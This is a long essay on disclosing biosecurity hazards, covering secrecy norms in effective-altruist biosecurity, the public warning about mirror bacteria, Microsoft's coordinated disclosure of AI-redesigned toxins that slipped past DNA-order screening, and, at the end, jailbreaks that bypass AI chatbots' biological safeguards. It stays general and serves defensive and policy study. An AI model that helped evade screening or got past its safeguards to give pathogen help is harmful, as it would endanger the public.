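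Experts disagreed about how much harm the horsepox paper could do. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, concluded that making such viruses would remain technically difficult even after publication, which limits who could misuse the work. Gronvall had also written about information hazards with Lewis, so the disagreement did not neatly divide cautious outsiders from relaxed biologists.

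The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch was less concerned about the research that recreated an extinct virus than about the publicity. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Scientists recreate extinct virus, sparking concern*, he said that demonstrating the synthesis was possible and then writing news stories about it would attract people who "might have never known about that". According to *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), specialists already knew such a synthesis was feasible, but the news articles made this clear to everyone else.

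The horsepox synthesis fits the unilateralist's curse only loosely. The model describes people who all want the common good but differ in their estimates of an action's value, whereas Tonix also had a product to develop. Nobody knows how many other teams had considered the experiment and decided against it. If the main cause was a commercial incentive, requiring an outside review before scientists begin will help more than asking them to doubt their own judgement. Koblentz (2020) observed in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that hardly anyone reacted when Tonix announced in January 2020 that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox.

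Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing information in whatever way most favours defenders over attackers, rather than always staying silent. The parts of a weapon that are hardest to work out are the most dangerous to publish, but the best approach also depends on who the attackers are. A few highly skilled attackers have probably thought of the easy ideas already, so sharing those ideas widely helps defenders more. If there are many unskilled attackers, even an easy idea may be the step that most of them would have missed.

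Instead of publishing everything or telling nobody, a finder can check who receives the details, or describe a result in specialist language without pointing out how someone could misuse it. Specialist language protects less than it did in 2018, because anyone can now use an AI model to understand a technical paper. Checking recipients is more promising, and the finder can still tell more people later, whereas nobody can take back a public post.

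### Complaints from inside the movement

Some effective altruists thought the caution had become automatic. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish argued in *Bioinfohazards* (2019) that people stopped conversations by saying "info hazard", even when the information was already public, and wouldn't explain why the information was dangerous because the explanation might be hazardous too.

They took the risks of sharing information seriously, and pointed out that careless people can be as dangerous as malicious ones. For example, in 1997 a disease that kills rabbits began to spread in New Zealand after officials refused to approve it for pest control. The authorities believed farmers had smuggled it in and released it.

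But the post also lists risks of secrecy, including the risk that nobody stops dangerous work. In the early 1970s a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory mentioned a plan to use a virus to put bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. An outside scientist warned Berg that the virus caused tumours in small animals, a danger the laboratory hadn't fully considered. In 1974 American microbiologists paused this kind of research until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues cite that pause as a way of lifting the unilateralist's curse, and it was possible only because the scientists could discuss their concerns.

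Lewis replied in the comments that information hazards were often not the main reason for discretion. Lewis argued that biosecurity was a mature field with powerful interests and delicate politics, where a clumsy newcomer could discredit a good idea or alienate officials whose support it needed. Spiracular, who co-wrote the post, accepted much of this but found the emphasis on credentials alienating.

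Lewis's reply explains much of the silence, but it also supports the complaint. Tact and security are different reasons for keeping quiet, and they justify different amounts of secrecy. A newcomer who hears only "info hazard" can't tell which reason applies.

*How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a 2023 post, reports that because of this secrecy, newcomers tend to settle on a small "gospel" of approved projects, such as protective equipment (PPE) and germ-killing ultraviolet light (UVC). One biosecurity researcher complained of hearing "are you going to do PPE or UVC?" too often. Newcomers also have little basis for choosing between published risk estimates when they can't see the detailed reasons behind them. The philosopher Toby Ord guessed that the existential risk from engineered pandemics was about 3% over a century, while 80,000 Hours, which advises effective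 altruists on careers, put the risk from biological catastrophes at around 0.1%.

Outsiders have the same difficulty. David Thorstad, a philosopher who suspects that effective altruists exaggerate biological risks, asked senior people in the movement to describe the danger, and they told him the details were too hazardous to share. He suggested they ask a government health agency or the CIA to assess their concerns independently, and they refused. One of them admitted to understanding why he couldn't believe them. Their refusal leaves everyone else unable to tell whether they were right.

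Insiders may not be able to find out either. According to the governance post, Open Philanthropy effectively controlled who could build up the movement's biosecurity community, and its staff were unusually cautious and too busy to explain their reasoning to many people. The post's author, who had a scholarship from the foundation, describes junior members deferring to senior ones without understanding why. If 20 people hold a view because the same funder holds it, their agreement is little more evidence than one opinion. A commenter on the critical post about the curse made the same point about followers of a guru, and advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". That is hard to do when people can't discuss the evidence.

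Secrecy can also confer status. Someone who hints at a danger too terrible to describe gains authority without having to prove the claim, and a colleague who asks for details may look reckless. Spiracular thought that many effective altruists had "a better grasp of the infohazard meme" than of biosecurity itself. There is little direct evidence that people keep secrets to gain status. The status goes mostly to people with established reputations, and secrecy can hurt a junior researcher's career because employers can't judge work they aren't allowed to see.

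Bakerlee and Alexanian accept much of the criticism. They answer "Agreed, it's awful" to the question of whether their norms are bad for clear thinking, and say that even the best balance between openness and secrecy would probably feel frustrating.

### A manual, a hotline and a private forum

The governance post proposes a clearer manual, a hotline and a private online forum. A commenter asked why Bakerlee and Alexanian's guidance wasn't already the manual. The post's author replied that it was written for reading groups and didn't cover what people could put in a blog post, a shared document or a conversation with an AI model. Alexanian added that some respected colleagues wanted stricter and more formal rules, while others thought the guidance encouraged too much secrecy and deference.

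The hotline would let a newcomer text a trusted person to ask whether something was an information hazard. It could prevent careless mistakes, and quick answers might also stop people from avoiding harmless subjects. But it would spread one person's judgement, including their errors, across the whole community, and a yes or no without reasons would teach the newcomer very little.

A secure forum with restricted membership would better support independent thinking, because members could challenge each other's reasons. But somebody would have to choose the members, and Bakerlee and Alexanian warn that trustworthiness is very hard to judge. They cite Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who passed every check and spied for Moscow. A forum would also collect many dangerous ideas in one place, so a single leak could expose them all.

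In another reply, the head of biosecurity grants at Effective Giving, an organisation that advises donors, wrote that much of the field's silence came from staff lacking the time to write things up and worrying about public relations and upsetting donors, not from concern about dangerous information. The commenter argued that these obstacles are easier to remove, and that more open debate about harmless subjects, such as how to strengthen the norm against biological weapons, would make up for some of what people can't discuss.

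None of this would satisfy Thorstad, who wanted someone outside the movement to check its claims. Vetted reviewers with no ties to the movement's funders could check them without publishing the details, and would be less likely to make the same errors as the people whose claims they were checking. Scientists worried about mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, went further and publicly explained why they were worried.

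## Mirror bacteria: publishing a danger that has no remedy

On December 12, 2024, 38 scientists warned that nobody should build mirror bacteria. These bacteria did not exist, nobody yet knew how to make them, and the scientists could think of no defence that would reliably stop them from spreading. With support from Open Philanthropy, the group published an article in Science and a 299-page technical report, even though the case for silence is strongest for dangers like this.

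### Life with the opposite handedness

Many molecules are chiral, meaning they come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would have the opposite handedness, but its parts would fit together as well as those of an ordinary bacterium. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all these molecules at once, so somebody would have to build a mirror bacterium.

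The danger is that the immune system might not stop mirror bacteria. It recognises invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, and the molecules of mirror bacteria would have the reverse shape. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy body clears them. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) warns that a body might fail to clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply until they killed it. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria either, and mirror bacteria could still feed, because some common nutrients are identical to their mirror images.

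The group could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Mirror antibiotics or engineered crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across the world's ecosystems. Scientists could make the bacterium depend on nutrients found only in a laboratory, but someone else could then remove that safeguard fairly easily. The benefits looked small by comparison, since chemists can already make useful mirror molecules without a living cell.

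### From a grant to a warning

The basic idea was already public in 1992, when two chemists wrote that escaped mirror life would have "a built-in immunity" to attack from normal life (quoted in McCarty and Moorhouse, *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*). Few people took this seriously while the technology seemed remote. In February 2019 about 30 biologists and ethicists, none of them immunologists, met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute recalled in an article by Ornes (2026), *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. The foundation went on to fund early work, as did agencies in China and Germany.

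That same year, Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biosecurity risks that included mirror life. Esvelt grew worried but was not an expert in all the fields involved. In February 2022 he described the problem to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman could not reassure him and consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, none of whom could dismiss the concern.

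The group grew to include people who had wanted to build the organism, among them Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant and was embarrassed that she hadn't noticed the danger herself. From late 2023, the group tried to prove itself wrong by presenting experts with the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence and asking them to refute it. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, at first saw no problem, because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after considering the earlier steps of the immune response, in which immune cells must detect and seize an invader using chiral receptors.

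In the second half of 2024 the group wrote its report and briefed the White House, US security and science agencies, the United Nations, and the governments of Britain and Singapore. It reached the Chinese government indirectly. "We were trying to not blindside anybody," Glass told Ornes.

Almost three years passed between Esvelt's conversation with Relman and publication, far longer than a software embargo. The group could wait because it thought the organism was at least a decade away. The process also guarded against the unilateralist's curse better than most. Esvelt could have published alone in 2022, but dozens of specialists first looked for a mistake, including some whose careers would have benefited from finding one. The agreement of 38 people is still weaker evidence than it appears, because those who found the argument convincing were more likely to join.

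### The rationale for public release

The technical report opens with a short "Rationale for Public Release". The group concedes that publication draws attention to a potentially destructive technology, which isn't always the best way to reduce a threat, then gives two reasons for publishing in this case.

One reason to publish the danger is that well-meaning scientists would otherwise probably build mirror bacteria. Several laboratories had this as a long-term goal, and public agencies were funding steps towards it. Researchers who didn't know about the danger might even make the bacteria more dangerous, for example by altering them to be easier to feed in the laboratory. An accident could then do irreversible harm.

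The 2019 grant is good evidence for this. It is less obvious that the warning had to be public, but a private letter to the few laboratories trying to make a mirror cell would have missed many researchers who were contributing to mirror life without aiming at it. Chemists were making ever larger mirror molecules while biologists were learning to assemble cells from non-living parts, and Ornes reports that neither group knew how far the other had got. A private letter would also have missed the students and funders who took up the idea ten years later, and an agency that turns down a promising proposal needs a reason it can give the applicants.

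The other reason was that the report gave attackers little they could use soon, while publishing it could stop respectable laboratories from doing most of the work for them. The group estimated that building a mirror bacterium within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and free access to specialised supplies. Attackers could not manage that alone. The task might stay difficult for a long time if scientists avoided making a few critical components and suppliers watched who bought certain materials. Those controls require public discussion, and the group wanted it to begin before technical progress made the organism easier to build.

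This second reason holds only for a time, because a report published in 2024 will still be available in 2045, when the work may be much cheaper. Publication is therefore safe in the long run only if someone builds the controls. Some doubt even the present barrier. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes the geneticist George Church, one of the 38, as saying that "somebody who is sufficiently mischievous could start with what we've already published". But much work would remain after that start, and Church was referring to the existing scientific literature, which would have stayed in print even if no one had publicized the danger.

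The two reasons also depend on different assumptions about timing. Mirror bacteria must be close enough that scientists might build them, but far enough away that an attacker can't yet. The group's estimate of 10 to 30 years meets both conditions.

Immune systems depend on handedness, and nobody can patch that vulnerability in every living thing. Publication can still protect people by persuading the only people capable of creating the threat not to create it. In their example of a new weapon design, Bakerlee and Alexanian assume that keeping quiet delays the danger, but keeping quiet about mirror bacteria would have let the work on them continue.

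### A danger that outsiders could examine

Some effective altruists welcomed the report because it gave people at least one worst-case threat they could discuss in reasonable detail. One wrote in an online discussion that biosecurity had seemed "cloaked in secrecy", which made it hard for outsiders to judge how serious the risks were or to care about them. Another reader replied that there were already public examples, such as the disputed experiments on making viruses more dangerous. A third hadn't realised that people in biosecurity worried about information hazards, and wondered whether that was why they heard so little about biosecurity.

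The report does give sceptics like Thorstad something to examine, but they can't learn much from it about the dangers that remain secret. The group published this danger because it had unusual features, so it isn't representative of the rest.

Outsiders soon disputed some points. A commenter on *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the chance that a mirror bacterium would be meaningfully more dangerous to people than the bacterium it mirrors at under 1%, partly because antibodies can recognise many kinds of unnatural substances. Hand first thought of antibodies too, and his answer about the earlier steps also applies here. A harder objection is that glycans, complex sugars on the surface of cells, vary in handedness across nature, so immune systems may already be able to recognise some of those on a mirror bacterium.

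Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, expected mirror bacteria to compete poorly with ordinary ones. He was also unconvinced by an alarm raised so early, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. He later told Ornes that the danger was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he wanted the discussion to continue.

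Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, thinks experiments could settle some of this without bringing anyone closer to making a mirror organism. He says in *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) that the most urgent question is whether the immune system would fail to detect the bacteria. The centre's computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on them, but the evidence on immunity is less certain. Publication allowed this kind of outside checking, which secrecy had delayed in the case of the botulinum toxin.

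### Ting Zhu's checkpoint

The most detailed case against early restrictions comes from Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules. In a comment in Nature, Zhu (2025) wrote that a mirror organism "lies well beyond the reach of present-day science". His group had taken nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It had been working since 2016 on a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins, and was still years from finishing. Nobody could yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts.

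Zhu belongs to a group of scientists who have pledged to prevent the creation of dangerous organisms, but he worries that fear of a distant possibility will stop useful research now. Mirror molecules last longer in the body and provoke a milder immune response, so dozens are in development as drugs, and a mirror ribosome could make such drugs much faster to discover. He compares early limits to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. He proposes instead that when someone first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts, governments should decide what rules they need. They would still have time, because a mirror version would be much harder to make.

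Zhu's proposal depends on how much harder it would be to build a mirror cell than an ordinary artificial cell. McCarty and Moorhouse think most of the difficulty lies in making any artificial cell, and that the same methods could then produce a mirror one. If they are right, most of the difficulty would already be overcome by the time research reached Zhu's checkpoint. Nobody has built either kind of cell, so there is no direct evidence. The harm from waiting too long could be irreversible, which favours acting before the checkpoint, at least on work whose only purpose is to create a mirror organism.

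The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Adamala and colleagues recommended no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules. They wanted to forbid work aimed at creating a mirror organism and to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. The main dispute is over the mirror ribosome. Zhu wants to build one to make drugs, but Adamala would stop there because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward.

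Zhu's evidence also supports the decision he criticises, because the further away mirror life is, the less an attacker gains from reading about it. If he is right, the main harm from the warning is lost or delayed research rather than a greater risk of attack.

### Statements, refusals and few rules

Two members of the group wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Publication doesn't fully explain this, because Adamala and Glass had changed their minds in private conversations before the report appeared. But the public warning reached people whom the group could not have approached one by one.

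After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Conferences followed in Paris and Manchester, and the US National Academies held a workshop. Several funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, announced that they would not pay for work leading to a mirror microbe. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

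In 2026 the United Nations Secretary-General's scientific advisers and the World Health Organization published explanations of the risk, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter from biosecurity groups. An American and a Chinese policy organisation jointly called for national and international frameworks to guard against it. The British government promised to work towards identifying and reducing the risks. The National University of Singapore planned another international meeting for the autumn.

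None of these steps makes it illegal to build a mirror bacterium. In February 2026, Fady was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not at least adopted a moratorium on work meant to create one, a request he considered uncontroversial. Britain's main public research funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many scientists and officials at first thought self-regulation might be enough, but reacted very differently once her team showed them plausible ways it could fail.

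Two years later, the group's first reason for publishing has held up better than its second. Well-meaning scientists appear to have stopped, and voluntary promises work well for them. But promises won't restrain someone malicious once the technology is cheap, and the controls the group hoped for on components and materials are still mostly proposals.

### If one person could already build it

Suppose instead that a finder learns of a pathogen that one malicious person with ordinary training could make today. A public warning would not deter that person and might give them the idea. Governments and scientists would not have a decade to build controls either, because a reader could start at once. Neither reason for releasing the mirror bacteria report applies in this case, so the finder would do better to tell only the few people who could develop a defence or restrict the materials.

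Disclosure is harder when a well-meaning laboratory is about to create something that a malicious person could then copy. Someone has to warn the laboratory, but a public warning would also alert the malicious person. If the finder knows which laboratory it is, privately warning its scientists and their funder can achieve most of what publication achieved for mirror bacteria. If dozens of unknown laboratories might take the same step, the finder may have to publish a general warning against that line of research, without explaining what makes it so easy to misuse.

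The right answer about whether to publish a particular danger can also change over time. The two scientists in Think Global Health wrote that if the technology for mirror bacteria became feasible, it was hard to imagine how anyone could stop a sufficiently motivated bad actor. Someone who first noticed the problem then would have much less reason to publish it than the group had in 2024.

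## The Paraphrase Project: coordinated disclosure for DNA-order screening

Unlike an immune system, the software that checks orders for synthetic DNA can be updated. In autumn 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign a toxin so that this software no longer recognised it. They told a few officials and the companies that could repair the software, kept the finding confidential during the repairs, and published it in Science in October 2025.

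### How companies check an order

Companies that make custom DNA can deliver short pieces within 24 hours and whole genes in about a week, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025). Before making anything, a careful company screens the sequence and checks who the customer is, for example by looking up their employer and published research.

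Leading companies took up DNA-order screening voluntarily. In 2009 they founded an industry group that became the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The US health department issued its own recommendations in 2010. By October 2025 the consortium had more than 40 members in ten countries.

Governments publish lists of dangerous organisms and toxins, but Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* points out that these lists are not organised by sequence. Somebody has to work out which stretches of DNA screening software should look for, and companies have not always agreed.

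Tessa Alexanian, who co-wrote the guidance on information hazards for reading groups, was by then technical lead at IBBIS, a nonprofit that works on safeguards for biological research. In Microsoft's *Ideas* (2025), a podcast with four members of the project, she explained that this checkpoint matters because a dangerous protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, which usually requires DNA.

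### Thousands of versions of ricin

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was helping to organise a workshop on AI and biosecurity and wanted a concrete case to present to the guests. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer, whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that screening would miss it. The project is named after paraphrasing, which changes a sentence's words but keeps its meaning.

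Microsoft researchers began with the poison ricin and produced thousands of altered versions. Microsoft then asked the heads of two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to test their screening on these versions. Almost all of them passed the screening. Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, tried 10,000 versions and saw them go through "like a hot knife through butter", according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025).

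Horvitz and Wittmann wrote a short paper and showed it to a few trusted people. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, brought the paper to the workshop and said, "You probably don't want to distribute this." A biosecurity official in the White House science office called the result the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. In computer security, a zero day is a flaw that defenders don't yet know about, so they have had no time to prepare.

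### Borrowing an emergency team

Horvitz asked Charlie Bell, who ran Microsoft's security division, and Bell's staff how they handled zero days. On their advice, he set up something like a computer emergency response team, the kind of group CERT/CC is named after. The group brought together people who understood the flaw and people who could repair it, and kept the details confidential until the repair was ready.

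The members came from Microsoft, the two DNA companies, three makers of screening software, IBBIS and the University of Birmingham. Their initial views on secrecy differed. James Diggans of Twist had argued in 2019 for a public database of dangerous sequences, whereas Alexanian's guidance leaned towards caution.

Beal asked early on whom the group could safely tell. The members reasoned that they could include anyone who already had the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours. For such a person, Beal said, "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them". This is a sensible test of how much the technical details would add to a person's abilities, but not of whether the person is trustworthy. A hostile expert might be able to repeat the experiment but never have thought of trying it, and then merely telling them the idea would be dangerous.

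Wittmann recalled that all the major screening systems had a first fix within a week or two. The group then took much longer to find out whether the fix worked only for ricin.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Microsoft finds the flaw and tells two DNA companies and a few officials |
| One or two weeks later | Major screening systems have a first fix |
| About July 2024 | The group tells the members of the industry consortium about the flaw and where to get updated software |
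| December 2024 | The group posts a preliminary paper without the most sensitive details |
| October 2, 2025 | Science publishes a fuller paper |

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* puts the confidential work on the flaw and its repair at ten months, longer than the 216 days that Project Zero allowed for Spectre and Meltdown. During that time, consortium members outside the group didn't know to look more carefully at unusual orders. Diggans said members were grateful that they heard about the problem only once there was a solution. He chaired the consortium and belonged to the group, so he was not a neutral witness, but the reaction is plausible. A company that can't yet repair its software gains less from an early warning, and each additional company told is another possible source of a leak.

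The long embargo was still risky because the tools Wittmann used were free and, by the group's own reasoning, a capable person could repeat the work in hours. The vulnerability stayed secret for ten months, probably because few people were looking for it.

### What the tests measured

For the larger test, the group chose 72 proteins, of which 62 were toxins that governments commonly control and 10 came from viruses. AI tools produced a few hundred to a couple of thousand versions of each, about 70,000 in all. The group then used computer predictions to pick the versions most likely to work like the originals.

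Before the updates, some tools caught far more of these more likely versions than others did, and some caught hardly any. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) report in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that the updates greatly improved detection. According to The Tech, the updated tools identified almost all of the potentially hazardous sequences. An attacker still needs only one version that the tools miss.

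The group never made any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, called this an important limitation, which the researchers acknowledged. Turning a digital sequence into a useful quantity of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money, and many of the designs might be impossible to make.

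A later laboratory study tested the same general idea with harmless proteins. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study suggested the AI tools tested may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and escapes the updated software. The 2023 finding was therefore solid evidence of a gap in screening, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have used the gap to obtain a weapon. Repairing it was still worthwhile because it took few resources and the design tools were improving.

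The 2026 paper also gave four updated screening tools a harder test. Two did well without changes, and newer versions of the other two did better. But the researchers expect this type of software to become less effective as design tools improve, and a good enough design tool could defeat it altogether. They want software that predicts what a protein does instead of checking what it resembles, but no such system is ready for use.

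### Deciding what to print

Repairing the software took far less time than agreeing on what to say about it. Wittmann said the group wrote its first paper within a month, extended it within two, and then spent one and a half to nearly two years working out how to release it.

The group consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some thought nobody should ever share such information because the worst outcome could be catastrophic, while others thought nobody could build defences without it. *Science* rejected the first version of the paper as too vague for other scientists to reproduce, and the reviewers asked for some of the details the group had held back.

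The bird flu papers raised the same problem in 2012, when the US government could find no workable way to share the details with only some people. This time the group created one, publishing much of what the preliminary paper had left out and placing the rest with IBBIS, which releases it under tiered access.

To decide what to restrict, the group asked how much each item would help someone who already had the public tools. Three kinds of material seemed likely to help: the redesigned sequences, the record of which ones the screening software had caught, and the computer code. Each has its own access tier. Anyone can read the paper, which includes the general method and the overall results.

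A researcher who wants more data applies to IBBIS and gives a name, an affiliation and a purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. Alexanian said that applicants should usually succeed if they have a reason for wanting the data and either belong to a recognisable institution or have a good explanation for not belonging to one. Rejected applicants receive the committee's reasons and can reply. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

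Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the arrangement indefinitely. The rules allow for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. According to Microsoft, this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

This answers several of the questions that Gottron and Shea raised about the influenza papers. IBBIS stores the details, and scientists who enter the field later can still apply for access. Researchers can also publish work that builds on the restricted part. The 2026 paper is an example, and its own sensitive data is also stored with IBBIS. The question about leaks is answered least well. A signed agreement may deter a scientist with a career to protect, but nobody can retrieve a file once it is on the internet.

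IBBIS is also less independent than the neutral third party Keim wanted after the botulinum dispute, since Alexanian co-wrote the paper and Microsoft pays for the programme. Independence matters less here than in the botulinum case, because the group had already given the people responsible for the defence what they needed.

Even the less detailed preliminary paper contained enough data to make the warning more persuasive. Alexanian said that in January 2025, scientists who had signed commitments on responsible protein design were excited to see a paper with concrete data. Many earlier papers on AI and biosecurity had contained very little, often because their authors feared information hazards. Bakerlee and Alexanian's guidance had acknowledged this drawback of secrecy, and the group reduced it without releasing everything.

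### Why the software method worked

The group was able to follow the usual steps of coordinated disclosure because the flaw was in software. Fixing it meant updating a set of programs, which did not require making toxins such as ricin any less poisonous. The group could identify the companies that maintained the programs, telephone them and ask their engineers to help. Employees of three of the software makers and both DNA companies co-authored the paper.

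A biological danger with no vendor cannot be patched this way. If Microsoft's researchers had instead found a way to make an existing toxin resist every treatment, the same confidential group could have met for ten months and had nothing to update. The project is therefore good evidence that biology can adopt the customs of computer security for the software, machines and databases that protect people from dangerous organisms, but little evidence that it can do so for the organisms themselves.

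The project also differed from Project Zero's practice in that its vendors wanted to help. Diggans described his first reaction as "gratitude and excitement". The group could therefore wait to publish until companies had widely adopted the updates, without a deadline to pressure them. If a company had ignored the report, a finder would have needed some other way to make it act.

The update was a less final fix than a software patch often is. Diggans noted that a new tool would have no fixed set of dangerous sequences to detect, because AI can rewrite almost any protein that might cause concern. He wanted the study repeated every six months, because the AI tools it tested were two years old by the time the paper appeared. Horvitz likewise imagined screening software updating regularly in the background, as Windows does.

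### One flaw in many tools

In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (2026), Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain that the vulnerabilities researchers most often study in screening tools tend to affect several tools at once. These vulnerabilities come from changes in biological knowledge and from inconsistencies in the public databases the tools rely on, so different companies can have the same weakness without sharing any code. Flaws in other software often leave competing products unaffected, because companies usually write their own code.

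This makes a private report to one vendor inadequate. If that vendor fixes its product and announces the fix, it may show attackers how to get past other vendors' products. The finder needs to reach all the affected companies, and they need to agree on when to disclose the flaw. CERT/CC coordinates this for software flaws that affect many products, but a biologist who finds a weakness in screening may not know which companies to contact or whether they can be trusted with it.

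The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which IBBIS hosts, is trying to fill that role. It mainly defines which sequences screening tools should catch, and has classified more than 1.1 million of them. Its more than 30 member organisations include all the major makers of screening tools, the gene synthesis consortium and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Someone who finds a flaw can therefore contact it to reach nearly everyone who would have to fix the problem.

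Besides the Paraphrase Project, consortium members have taken part in a coordinated response to a study of "split toxins" led by Ben-Gurion University in Israel, which raised another possible weakness in screening. The consortium has since drawn up data-sharing agreements based on normal practice in computer security. Alexanian and colleagues say it now wants a standing working group, so that outside testers and the companies that maintain the tools don't have to organise a new response each time.

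A permanent group could save a lot of time. The Paraphrase team had to invent its procedures, and both Wittmann and Alexanian hope the next team will be faster. But the same companies would hear about each flaw, repair it and help decide when to tell the public. This is efficient when vendors are willing, but a slow vendor might welcome the lack of a deadline. Agreeing on a date to publish at least a general description would protect against such delays, and tiered access means the description need not include the dangerous details.

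Money is a more immediate problem. Microsoft's endowment pays for access to the Paraphrase data indefinitely, but the consortium (SBRC) has funding only until the end of 2026. It has asked donors for between $162,500 and $539,800 to cover another year, and says it would have to slow its work without more money.

### Companies that don't screen

Updating screening software doesn't help if a company doesn't screen its orders. The think tank IFP makes this criticism of the whole field in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). It argues that people are drawn to the problem of AI-designed sequences because it is technically interesting, but an attacker doesn't need AI to get past a company that never checks. IFP counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that make gene-length DNA, about a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States. Two decades of voluntary measures have not persuaded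 enough of them to screen.

Companies have little reason to screen DNA orders. Nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, and if somebody did, investigators would struggle to trace the DNA to its manufacturer. The company pays for screening, while the public benefits. Free software can check sequences cheaply, but checking customers has cost more. One study that IFP cites put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI.

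IFP wants more than 80% of providers to screen by 2030. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars carried it, because thieves couldn't tell which cars had one. The comparison makes DNA screening look more effective at low coverage than it is in IFP's own model, where raising coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing and large gains come only above 50 or 60%. A likely reason is that LoJack led the police to the thief, whereas a company that only declines an order leaves the customer free to try another provider.

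IFP also advises against publishing a list of companies that screen, because it would show attackers which ones to avoid. Bakerlee and Alexanian ask people not to name companies that don't screen. Here the people withholding these names know the fix and are waiting for governments to require it.

The US government took a step in that direction on November 5, 2026. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the new policy requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from approved suppliers, which must check both customers and orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening, but pointed out that the agency responsible for it was not guaranteed enough money.

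Approving suppliers may work against the secrecy that IFP recommends, since researchers have to know which suppliers qualify and attackers can probably find out too. But American research money can influence companies that aren't subject to American law. IFP spoke to a German provider that had adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to remain eligible for US grants.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could extend the requirement to all customers and that the legal text already exists. Kevin Esvelt hopes companies will start screening every order anyway, now that they have to do it for some.

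## Bypassed biological safeguards in AI models

DNA-order screening can stop an attacker who is trying to buy materials. AI developers try to stop attackers earlier, by training chatbots to refuse dangerous biology questions and by running separate programs that block risky questions and answers. People regularly get around both safeguards. A safeguard bypass, often called a jailbreak, gets a model to give help that its developer meant to block. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful questions.

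If someone outside the company gets past these protections and the chatbot explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous, that person has both a way around the safeguard and the explanation. The developer can address the bypass, but nobody can make the information harmless.

### The bypass and the answer

A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can fix a bypass of its safeguards for every user at once. After the fix, the finder can describe the method without helping attackers much. Computer security's practice of reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after a deadline therefore suits these bypasses, especially since other people testing the same chatbot may find them too.

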